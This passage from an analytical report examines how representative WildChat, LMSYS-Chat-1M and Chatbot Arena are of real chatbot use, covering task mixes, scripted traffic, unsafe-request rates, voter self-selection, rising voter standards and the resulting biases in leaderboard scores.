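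Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tested whether WildChat's users are unusual by comparing them with users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They applied the same 30-topic classifier to WildChat conversations from before September 2024 and to conversations from about 12,000 Copilot users active between April and September 2024. They averaged within each user first, so everyone in a group counted roughly equally however much they wrote.

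The table gives some of the results as percentages of conversations. Occasional users were active on 1 to 10 days and frequent users on 26 or more.

| Topic | Copilot, occasional | Copilot, frequent | WildChat, occasional | WildChat, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Business and finance | 9.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
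| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Home and car | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Even WildChat's occasional users asked for creative writing and programming more often than Copilot's most frequent users did, and they asked less about travel, cars and household matters. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that WildChat over-represents "power users", probably because of where its researchers hosted it. They cautioned against treating the dataset as typical of chatbot use.

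That conclusion is plausible, but some of the gap has other causes. Copilot is part of a search engine, and simple factual questions made up 62% of its conversations at the start of the period, so it is not a neutral baseline. The Copilot data comes only from the English-language interface, while nearly half of WildChat is in other languages. Microsoft could identify users by their accounts and browser cookies, but WildChat provides only hashed IP addresses. A heavy WildChat user whose address changes every week would be counted as dozens of occasional users, so the occasional group would include some heavy users' requests.

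This last problem may help explain why two estimates disagree. Gupta and colleagues found 7.1% fiction when they counted each person once, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson found 21.6% creative writing among occasional users. Creative writing is a broader category than fiction, since it includes poems and songs, and Hicke and Tomlinson looked at all languages over a longer period. Still, a threefold difference is large, so nobody can yet say with much confidence what the ordinary WildChat visitor wanted.

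The mix of requests also changed quickly. Requests to write or rewrite text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of WildChat conversations in the period Hicke and Tomlinson studied, while factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. Among Copilot users, they found that individuals changed their habits very little and that new users with different habits produced most of the trends. If the same was true of WildChat, a developer who takes prompts from spring 2024 instead of spring 2023 is sampling a different group of users.

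### Templates and scripts

Some of the users were probably computer programs. WildChat gave free access to models that OpenAI charged developers to use, so anyone who could write a short script could use it to process data at the researchers' expense.

Hicke and Tomlinson looked for templated conversations in WildChat-4.8M, the later and larger release. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with exactly the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which made up 39% of the dataset. The most common one appeared about 200,000 times and set up a chatbot with a playful personality for a group chat in an online game. Another was for turning short ideas into Midjourney prompts, which explains at least part of the group that *WildVis* had found. Others were for labelling financial terms, tidying lists of recipe ingredients, writing Russian descriptions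 of films, or checking whether a text was a job advertisement.

Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main comparison there. Removing the templates from the earlier data did not significantly change the trends they reported. In the later data, removing them shrank the spikes in traffic by more than half but still left implausibly large numbers of conversations. The rule is strict and misses any script whose fixed instructions are shorter than 500 characters or come after the text to be processed.

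Counting each address once would not solve the problem either, because the number of addresses jumped at the same time as the number of templates. Ordinary methods for limiting heavy users rely on each one keeping the same identifier.

Given the templates, scripts may also explain the surge of greetings, role play and personal reflection in Australian WildChat conversations. Ma and colleagues thought the surge might show people growing comfortable with chatbots. It came in 2025, when scripts were common. Conversations in the category for greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, so almost nobody replied to the chatbot's answer. This would be odd for people making small talk but expected from a program that forwards messages from a game chat one at a time. It is unknown whether such a program used Australian addresses.

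There is less evidence on repetition in Chatbot Arena. While testing a method for detecting abnormal voters, Chiang and colleagues hand-picked 25 users whose prompts were highly repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. They did not estimate how much of the data came from such users. Battles are less useful for scripted prompting because they return two answers from models the user can't predict, so the arena may have attracted fewer scripts than WildChat did.

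### Unsafe requests

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat both contain a good deal of sexual, hateful or violent text. The measured amount depends on the detection tool and the unit counted.

Zhao and colleagues checked every WildChat turn with two automatic filters, OpenAI's Moderation tool and an open program called Detoxify. Moderation flagged 6.05% of user turns and Detoxify flagged 8.12%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read some of the turns that only one filter had flagged and judged most of them to be toxic. This makes 10.46% a better estimate of the toxic share than 3.73%, although there were surely some toxic turns that neither filter flagged.

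Zhao and colleagues compared the datasets using Moderation alone. It flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, a difference too large to be due to sampling chance. Zheng and colleagues gave a higher figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 5%, but they counted the conversations in which any message, from the user or the chatbot, was flagged. Moderation flagged 3% of user requests in Chatbot Arena.

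Most of the unsafe material in WildChat is sexual, including 88.5% of the user turns that Moderation flagged, and much of it is fiction. Gupta and colleagues' counts imply that 71% of the English conversations with a toxic label were requests for stories or role play. A few people wrote most of the fiction, so they may also account for much of the toxicity. The 10.46% would then reflect the habits of a few hundred people more than those of visitors in general.

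Jailbreak prompts also contributed to the flagged content. These are ready-made texts that many visitors copied from the internet to get around a chatbot's rules. Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 1,300 users sent the seven most common ones a total of 9,845 times. The filters flagged roughly 276,000 user turns, so these seven texts can account directly for less than 4% of them. Their influence was probably greater, because a successful jailbreak is followed by other unsafe requests in the same conversation.

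In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of unsafe requests also varied by model. Moderation flagged a user message in 23% of the conversations with one version of Vicuna, LMSYS's own chatbot, but in only 3% of those with the default version. Visitors could choose their model outside battles, so people with such requests may have sought out one that would answer them. A few persistent users could also have produced this difference, since Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts. In battles the site picks the models, so voters cannot direct such requests to a particular model.

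Company records are not a good standard for comparing erotic content. Gupta and colleagues noted that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention it, although plenty of journalism shows that it exists. OpenAI's study left out banned accounts and deleted conversations. The public data has a similar gap, because the open version of WildChat-4.8M omits conversations that filters flagged as toxic. Hicke and Tomlinson used that version, which is probably why they found slightly less pornographic content in WildChat (0.4%) than among Copilot users (0.6%).

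### Comparison with the companies' own figures

Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and two universities conducted the largest published study of what people ask a chatbot. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and had a language model sort the messages into 24 categories. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, health advice and how-to questions, made up about 29% of messages. Writing fell from 36% to 24% within a year, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming.

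That is very different from the coders testing chatbots that Zheng and colleagues' clusters suggest. But estimates of how common programming is vary widely even among the companies, as the table shows.

| Data | Programming | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 6.7% | English conversations, by first prompt |
| WildChat, to August 2024 | 14.5% | average across occasional users |
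| WildChat, Australian addresses, to July 2025 | 6.1% | conversations |
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | 5.1% | average across occasional users |
| ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025 | 4.2% | messages on consumer plans |
| Claude, early 2025 | 33% | work-related conversations |

Chatterji and colleagues take the figure for Claude from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude for work. Anthropic excluded conversations with no possible link to a job, which explains part of the gap with ChatGPT. Counting only work messages for ChatGPT narrows the gap but does not close it. Technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10% of those messages by July 2025. Claude seems to have had more programmers among its users.

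Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of all ChatGPT messages in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggested that people had moved to coding agents and other tools that use the models directly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which follows ChatGPT use up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data therefore probably under-represents business and technical uses.

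There is therefore no single true distribution of tasks to compare the public datasets with. The distribution depends on which products are included, whether an hour with a coding agent counts as one request or hundreds, and whether one counts messages, conversations or people. OpenAI reports shares of messages, so a student who sends 20 messages counts 20 times as much as someone who sends one. A company that sells a coding assistant and a government that wants to know what citizens ask would reasonably make different choices.

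Studies of work must also decide which conversations are about work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) removes WildChat conversations that seem irrelevant to any occupation, then matches the rest to a US government list of job tasks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for examples of the work activities on that list and compared the results with Anthropic's index for January 2026. Of the activities it found, 95.8% also appeared in Anthropic's data, but these made up only 12.5% of the activities there and 31.3% of the usage. The search was deliberately strict and missed many real examples, so the public datasets contain more kinds of work than it found. Even so, a developer who relied on them would probably find few examples of many jobs that people already do with chatbots.

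### Which differences hold up

*How2Everything* (2026) sorted WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations into the categories OpenAI uses for ChatGPT and found "systematic skews" in both datasets relative to ChatGPT. The project relied on the ChatGPT figures to describe real-world use. Ma and colleagues applied the same categories to Australian WildChat conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Copilot provides a second test, with a different classifier and a different company. Three differences appear in both tests.

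The most consistent difference is that WildChat's users more often asked the chatbot to produce something. In the Australian data, users asked it to carry out a task in 74.8% of conversations, compared with 39.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. They asked for information or advice in 13.9%, compared with 42.1%. Scripts may have inflated the Australian figure. They affect Hicke and Tomlinson's data much less, and there requests to generate text had reached 55.3% in WildChat by August 2024 but only 11.6% in Copilot by the end of September.

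WildChat also overrepresents fiction, though by an uncertain amount. Chatterji and colleagues found that fiction was the least common of five kinds of writing on ChatGPT. Fiction and personal writing together made up a third of the writing category, so fiction was at most about 6% of all messages. In WildChat, fiction was 34% of English conversations and 8.5% of Australian ones. The English share falls to 7.1% when each user is counted once, so most of the excess seems to come from heavy users rather than from unusual interest in stories among visitors generally.

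Everyday practical questions are relatively rare. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of the Australian conversations, compared with 28.8% of ChatGPT messages, and WildChat's occasional users asked about travel, homes and cars far less often than Copilot's did. People had little reason to plan a holiday on an AI demonstration page when they could use a search engine or the chatbot on their phone.

WildChat has somewhat more programming than ChatGPT or Copilot and far less than Claude, so whether it has too much depends on the target population. The early datasets record only text and so contain almost no images, but OpenAI reports that making, finding and analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages by mid-2026.

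All of these comparisons concern conversations without votes. Chiang and colleagues published clusters of the prompts behind Chatbot Arena's votes, but no shares of broad tasks that could be compared with a company's figures. They acknowledged that prompts typed into a public chat page might not match how people use language models in specialised fields or inside other products. Gupta and colleagues, like the compar:IA team, suspected that the arena's game-like format changes what people type. For example, users may enter riddles with known answers to test the two models, rather than questions they need a chatbot to answer.

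## Which visitors vote and how they judge

Many people who enter a prompt in an arena leave without voting on the answers. Those who do vote receive no instructions about what makes an answer good. The recorded preferences therefore depend on which visitors vote and how carefully and strictly they judge.

### From prompt to vote

Only votes cast in battles, where visitors compare two anonymous models, count towards Arena's leaderboard. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors who chat with a single model cannot vote, and votes on two models that a visitor has picked do not count because those models are not anonymous. The votes that count therefore come from people who accepted two unknown models when they could have chosen a familiar one.

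People use battles and direct chat, the mode with a single model, for different tasks. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) compared the conversations about images that visitors had in each mode in 2024. Direct chats contained more homework, coding and diagrams, while battles contained more jokes, captions and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspected that people used direct chat for free help from commercial models with daily tasks. If so, votes are scarcer for the practical work that people most wanted done.

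Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site draws two new models for the next question and includes the winning answer in the conversation both receive. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that about 70% of votes between April and July 2025 were the first in their session, and that one session contained 118 votes.

A visitor's earlier votes in a session can affect later ones. Google's Gemini models won less often after the first vote, but LMArena found that the decline was smaller when a Gemini model had won the previous vote.

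In 2025 LMArena argued that not paying voters improves its data because "votes come from intrinsic motivation" and nobody has to vote when unsure. The argument is reasonable about how carefully people vote, since paid raters have a reason to rush. But an interest in comparing models also makes the visitors unusual. Voters get only the models' names in return, which matter little to someone who just wanted a recipe.

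On compar:IA, self-selection also extends to the choice of models, because visitors can select which pair to judge, which they can't do in Chatbot Arena's battles. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined 137,293 votes for one answer over another in French conversations and found that 72% came from randomly chosen pairs and 19% from pairs that visitors had selected. Even when visitors selected the pair, the site hid which model wrote which answer.

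### Battles that end without a vote

The clearest figure for missing votes comes from a part of Chatbot Arena where both models could search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 and 12,652 votes, so about 47% of the conversations had no vote. The site's overall totals for April 2025 suggest a much lower voting rate, probably below 20%. The rates may differ because visitors who opened a special tab for search models were keener to vote, and because the two sets of figures count long conversations differently.

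Other totals are harder to interpret. Arena's reported totals from June 2026 work out to about 12 votes per 100 conversations, but many of those conversations were direct chats with no voting. By February 2026, compar:IA had about four votes for every ten prompts, but a conversation can contain several prompts, and some visitors were taking part in workshops about comparing models.

Missing votes do not necessarily distort the result. Suppose a share p of the people who see two answers prefer A. Let v(A) be the probability that someone who prefers A votes, and v(B) the same for someone who prefers B. If we ignore ties, a reward model that fits the recorded votes learns this difference between the two scores:

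r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(v(A) / v(B))

The first term is the true preference of the people who saw the answers. The second is the error caused by who voted. If people who prefer A and people who prefer B vote at the same rate, the error is zero, even if 90% of visitors leave without voting. If people who prefer A are twice as likely to vote, the error is log 2, or 0.69, and an evenly split crowd would appear to prefer A by 67% to 33%. Attracting more visitors would not reduce the error, because the new visitors would vote at the same unequal rates.

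Someone who gets a working program from model B may copy it and leave without voting, while someone amused by model A's joke may stay to vote. A visitor annoyed by an error may vote to punish the model that made it. These are guesses, and they are difficult to check because the site cannot record the preferences of visitors who don't vote.

The answers can also affect how likely any visitor is to vote. If people tend to leave when two answers look alike, the data will contain too many pairs with an obvious difference. Undecided visitors can ask a follow-up question, but few seem to, since about 86% of the votes on unchanged models in the public log followed a single question.

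Arena has recently tried collecting votes from people who did not choose to enter a battle. In February 2026, it told users that battles might occasionally appear in direct chat, and that voting would return them to their chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the experiment has turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles since March, and the votes have counted towards the leaderboards since May. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder than those in ordinary battles, and more of them are about coding. This fits what Chou and colleagues found about images.

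These votes also had two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to account for both biases.

Ordinary battles show no sign of a preference for the left answer. In the 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 analyzed in *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the left answer won 35.8% of the time and the right answer 36.7%. On compar:IA, the left answer won 49.9% of the votes that had a winner. People who come to compare models apparently read both answers, whereas some of those interrupted mid-task probably click the first one to get back to work. Asking ordinary users to vote may therefore reduce self-selection but make the votes less careful. Some self-selection remains because users can skip the vote, and Arena discards the battles they skip.

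### How concentrated the votes are

Arena does not limit how often a person may vote. The public vote log contains nearly half a million voter identifiers, with an average of 3.7 votes each. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes on pairs of unchanged models. That is about 275,000 votes from four or five thousand identifiers, or roughly 55 to 70 each. The other identifiers averaged about 2.5 each.

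The measured concentration of arena votes is moderate. In WildChat, by comparison, 2% of the users who asked for fiction were responsible for more than 80% of it. But the true concentration of arena votes is uncertain. Votes look more concentrated than they are when several people share a network address, and less concentrated when one person's address changes.

Other volunteer arenas also have a small group of heavy voters. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users of a site for judging computer-generated 3D objects, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. The 3.7% of users with more than 50 votes must have cast at least 12% of the total, and their share could be much larger given the published figures, although the paper describes participation as broad rather than concentrated among "super voters".

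Heavy voters distort a reward model only if they judge differently from everyone else, and there is some evidence that they do. Chen and colleagues found that people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to choose "both are bad" than less experienced voters judging the same pairs of models in the same month. Frequent voters are therefore slightly harsher, but this finding doesn't show whether they also prefer different answers.

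### How careful the voters are

To check the quality of its votes, Chatbot Arena's operators asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 battles that visitors had already voted on. In each battle, GPT-4-Turbo had faced either Llama-2-13B, a small open model, or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer, checked facts with search engines, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Chiang and colleagues reported that the students agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

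Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles and two judges who both usually pick the same model will often agree. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2% and the first expert gave it 89.4%. Two judges who chose at random at these rates would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The table repeats this calculation for each pair of judges. The calculation ignores ties, so the chance figures are approximate.

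| Judges compared | Llama-2-13B battles: agreement | Expected by chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles: agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

The crowd agreed with an expert much more often than chance in only one of the four comparisons. Each figure could be off by several points by chance because there were so few battles. The check is therefore fairly weak evidence about the quality of individual votes.

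The students also gave GPT-4-Turbo higher win rates than the crowd did. Against Llama-2-13B, their figures were 89.4% and 86.9%, compared with the crowd's 81.2%. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, they were 82.5% and 89.4%, compared with 76.3%. Chiang and colleagues thought the crowd had mostly missed factual errors. If voters make such mistakes at random, a reward model will still learn which answers are better but will underestimate by how much. On the Bradley–Terry scale, GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13B was 1.46 in the crowd's votes and 2.13 and 1.89 in the students'.

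Chou and colleagues ran a similar check on votes about images, with four PhD students as the experts. On 100 battles, visitors agreed with the experts 72% of the time excluding ties and 56% including them, while the experts agreed with one another 77% and 59% of the time. These battles involved many pairs of models rather than one strong model against two weaker ones, so chance agreement was probably closer to 50%. The 72% figure is therefore better evidence of careful voting than the similar figures for GPT-4-Turbo.

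In a larger set of 516 battles, model scores based on the experts' choices correlated at 0.88 with scores based on visitors' votes. Many mistakes cancel out when a leaderboard averages thousands of votes for each model. But a reward model is trained on votes on individual answers, most of which appear in only one battle.

Miroyan and colleagues found 68% agreement between visitors and three experts on 100 web search battles, excluding ties. They pointed out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. A visitor who needed a quick answer may reject a thorough one that an expert would prefer, without either being wrong. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes the same difficulty in separating careless votes from real differences in taste.

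The three checks tested how carefully visitors voted and, to some extent, whether they checked facts, but not whether they were typical. Chiang and colleagues' experts were graduate students at the university that ran the site, so they and the visitors may share a taste for technical detail that most chatbot users lack.

Questions with a correct answer are a better test of how carefully people vote, because taste matters less. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to 2,143 mathematical prompts from the 2025 votes. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% includes ties and votes for the wrong answer, so voters did far better than chance. They made more mistakes on complicated formulas and on precise calculations such as taxes and discounts.

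When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because they preferred one answer's explanation or layout. More than 1,000 other prompts contained only a greeting such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, even though the answers were often almost the same. Jung and colleagues saw this as a sign of arbitrary voting. That is probably part of the explanation, but some voters may have preferred a friendlier reply. Greetings make up less than 1% of the data, so they can't distort it much.

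Some people vote before they have had time to read both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small arena that ran for four days that year, online and at a conference on language models. Its organisers rejected such votes, and all votes from browsers that usually cast them, which left 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%). Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. People who skim can evidently spot an irrelevant answer but may well miss a subtle mistake.

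People can also vote dishonestly to help or harm a particular model. Chatbot Arena's operators try to prevent this by hiding model names and looking for voters whose choices differ suspiciously from earlier votes on the same pairs. Chiang and colleagues tested the second method on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. This method could also flag honest people with unusual tastes, so applying it more aggressively might make the remaining voters more alike.

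### Voters became harder to please

Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse. The company may have changed the model, or users may have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations by studying votes on 33 dated model versions that companies had promised not to alter and 73 open models with fixed parameters. They had 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models from May 2023 to August 2024.

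They assumed that each voter has a minimum standard r. If the voter judges the answers to have qualities q(A) and q(B), the voter chooses "both are bad" when the better one falls short:

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

For an unchanged pair of models, more "both are bad" votes could mean that r has risen or that people notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues called both changes becoming pickier. The votes could also reflect harder prompts or changes to the site. To measure the trend, they fitted this equation:

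chance of "both are bad" = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own baseline, so β measures only how votes on the same two models changed over time. The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. Using only votes from 2024, it was 1.91 points. The "both are bad" share also rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

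The change does not show in the site-wide total, where "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023, so voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved.

#### Whether the prompts or the site caused the change

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation. When Chen and colleagues controlled for each prompt's language, length, subject and difficulty, the trend fell only to 1.57 points a month. For easy English questions without follow-ups, it was 1.30. They did not have the text of the prompts, so they could not compare votes on exactly the same question. Their closest substitute was to look at prompts marked in the log as frequently repeated, where the trend was 1.61 points but too uncertain to rule out zero.

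A company could also have kept a model fixed but changed its hidden instructions or length limits, which usually affects how much the model writes. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the trend was 1.16 points. When Chen and colleagues compared votes only within the periods between updates to the site's voting page, the trend was 1.03 points. The true rise may therefore be smaller than the headline figure, but it appears in all of these tests.

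#### The same people and new people

A change in who votes could produce the same trend if early visitors were easily impressed and later ones were sceptical. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 identifiers that were active for at least a month. These made up 6% of identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes on unchanged models. Within the same identifier, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. The rise was 2.30 points when they compared votes from the same identifier on the same pair of models more than a month apart, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes.

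Newcomers also became harsher. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes among identifiers' first recorded votes rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. These voters had no earlier votes in the log, so they probably formed their expectations elsewhere, for example by using ChatGPT. Later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people from those who came in 2023.

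The rise within identifiers is good evidence that a changing crowd does not fully explain the trend. It is weaker evidence about visitors in general, because people who return to an arena for months are unusual even among its users. Some identifiers also represent shared networks, whose users could have changed.

The share of "both are bad" votes could also rise because dissatisfied visitors became more likely to vote, even if nobody's standards changed. Suppose 20 of every 100 visitors dislike both answers, and all visitors vote a quarter of the time. Then 20% of the votes are "both are bad". If the dissatisfied visitors start voting a third of the time, the figure rises to 25%. Such a change would also have reduced the share of ties by about 0.4 points a month in 2024. Ties did not fall that year, which makes this explanation less likely, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

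#### The ranking stayed the same

Voters rejected more answers, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. Chen and colleagues examined votes that had a winner, in pairs where one model was clearly stronger. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of these votes, with a monthly trend of 0.00 points (standard error 0.13). If people had been voting more carelessly, its share should have moved towards 50%.

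The result is less clear for 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and models, and then partly recovered. About 92% of the votes on unchanged models date from 2024, so the evidence that preferences between answers were stable comes mainly from that year.

#### Correcting for the change

The rise was similar for most models, so analysts can correct for it. For example, if "both are bad" votes rise by 8 points over five months in one model's battles and by 7 points in battles between other, unchanged models, only 1 point needs an explanation specific to that model.

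Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. Afterward, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise. The method works even if the cause is unknown, as long as that cause affects all models about equally. But it requires the site to keep some old models in its battles, and Arena removes many of them as better ones appear.

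#### Labels from different years

The meaning of an absolute label such as "both are bad" depends on when a person gave it. At the measured rate, the chance that voters would reject the same pair of models rose by about 21 percentage points in a year. A developer who uses labels from both 2023 and 2024 to train a model to recognise acceptable answers is mixing two standards. Chen and colleagues noted that the shift could be useful if the aim is to follow what people want now, in which case the older labels need correcting.

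Votes that pick a winner are safer to combine, at least within 2024. A reward model trained only on these votes mostly avoids the problem, but one that counts the other votes as half a win for each side does not. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and voters become harder to please, so these votes fall from 65% to 52% of the total. The stronger model's score then falls from 61% to 59%, and the Bradley–Terry gap between the two models shrinks by about a fifth, although neither model has changed.

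Nobody has repeated this analysis on later votes. Ties and "both are bad" together made up 27.5% of the 2025 votes that Jung and colleagues studied, compared with 35.7% in the earlier log. The models were different and much better by then, so the lower figure is not evidence that voters' standards had stopped rising.

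## How votes from a mixed crowd become one score

When people with different tastes judge the same two answers, the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores reflects the average choice of those who voted.

Suppose AI enthusiasts make up 10% of the target population and prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. If the whole population voted, A would win 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 45% = 47.5% of the votes, so B would be slightly more popular. If enthusiasts instead cast 80% of the votes, A would win 65%. The table converts several such mixes into score differences and Elo points, the scale used on arena leaderboards (400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses).

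| Enthusiasts' share of votes | A's win rate | Score of A minus score of B | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | −0.10 | −17 |
| 20% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +0.30 | +53 |
| 80% | 65.0% | +0.62 | +108 |

The order flips once enthusiasts cast more than 20% of the votes. They would reach that share if each voted 2.25 times as often as everyone else. To reach 80%, each would have to vote 36 times as often. That is plausible on a specialist website, because enthusiasts could do it by visiting six times as often and casting six times as many votes per visit.

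Collecting more votes makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. With 1,000 votes from the crowd that is 80% enthusiasts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 23 Elo points either side of A's lead of 108, and with 100,000 votes it extends about 2. The population's true figure, −17, lies outside both intervals.

Chiang and colleagues calculate the leaderboard's intervals with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. This is useful because a mixed crowd's win rates usually don't follow the formula, even if each group's do. But the intervals cover only the chance variation from having a limited number of votes. The leaderboard's target specifies how often each pair of models should meet and doesn't adjust the mix of prompts or voters.

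### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average when people select themselves. Let G be 1 for a person who prefers A and 0 for anyone else, let R be 1 for a person who votes, and let f be the share of the population that votes. Then

average of G among voters − average of G in the population = cov(R, G) / f

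R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between voting and preferring A, and σ is the standard deviation of G in the population. The formula follows from algebra, so it holds however people came to vote, as long as their votes record their real preferences.

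Suppose 500,000 of the world's one billion chatbot users each vote once on the same two answers, and half of all users prefer A and half prefer B. Then f is 0.0005, √((1 − f)/f) is about 44.7, and σ is 0.5. If the correlation between voting and preferring A is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 44.7 × 0.5, or about 11 percentage points, so A appears to win by 61% to 39%.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size:

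effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

In this example, half a million self-selected votes would be about as accurate as the votes of roughly 20 people picked at random.

The correlation of 0.005 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for an arena. When so few people vote, the correlation could not exceed about 0.022 even if every voter preferred A, so 0.005 is not negligible. It means that 61 of every 100,000 people who prefer A vote, compared with 39 of every 100,000 who prefer B. The earlier example, in which enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes, implies a correlation of about 0.008 and an effective sample size of eight.

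Researchers cannot estimate the correlation from the votes alone, because everyone in the data voted. They also need to know the true result for the whole population, which elections provide. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 and found an average of −0.0044 among all respondents, or −0.0030 among those who had definitely voted. The respondents were 0.02% to 0.06% of each state's voters, close to the share in the arena example. The estimate from 4,222 respondents in Texas was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 19, and the estimate from 88 respondents in Wyoming was as accurate as one from a random sample of 17.

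That survey matched its respondents to the adult population, which an open website does not do, so 0.005 is not an extreme assumption for an arena. But distrust of pollsters may have kept Trump's supporters in particular from answering, and people's taste in chatbot answers might have less to do with their willingness to vote in an arena.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) provides another check by comparing three surveys with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. Its effective sample size in April was below 10. A survey by the polling firm Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses from a panel recruited by post, was only about 4 points too high in May.

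*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses missed by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 missed by 14. But small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the American study, objected that the measured correlation mixes selection with other errors, such as people misreporting whether they are vaccinated. It also argued that no single number can measure a survey's quality for every purpose. Both points apply to arenas. Careless votes would add error that doesn't come from selection, and the same crowd could be a good guide to which program works but a poor one to which tone people like.

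The formula does not predict how the error changes as a site grows. If the number of voters rose tenfold to five million and the correlation stayed at 0.005, the error would fall from 11 points to 3.5. If, instead, people who prefer A remained about 1.6 times as likely to vote as people who prefer B, the error would stay at 11 points. The second assumption seems more realistic for a site that grows by attracting more of the same kinds of people.

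### Which kinds of skew an analyst can repair

The remedy depends on whether the prompts, the voters or the decision to vote caused the skew.

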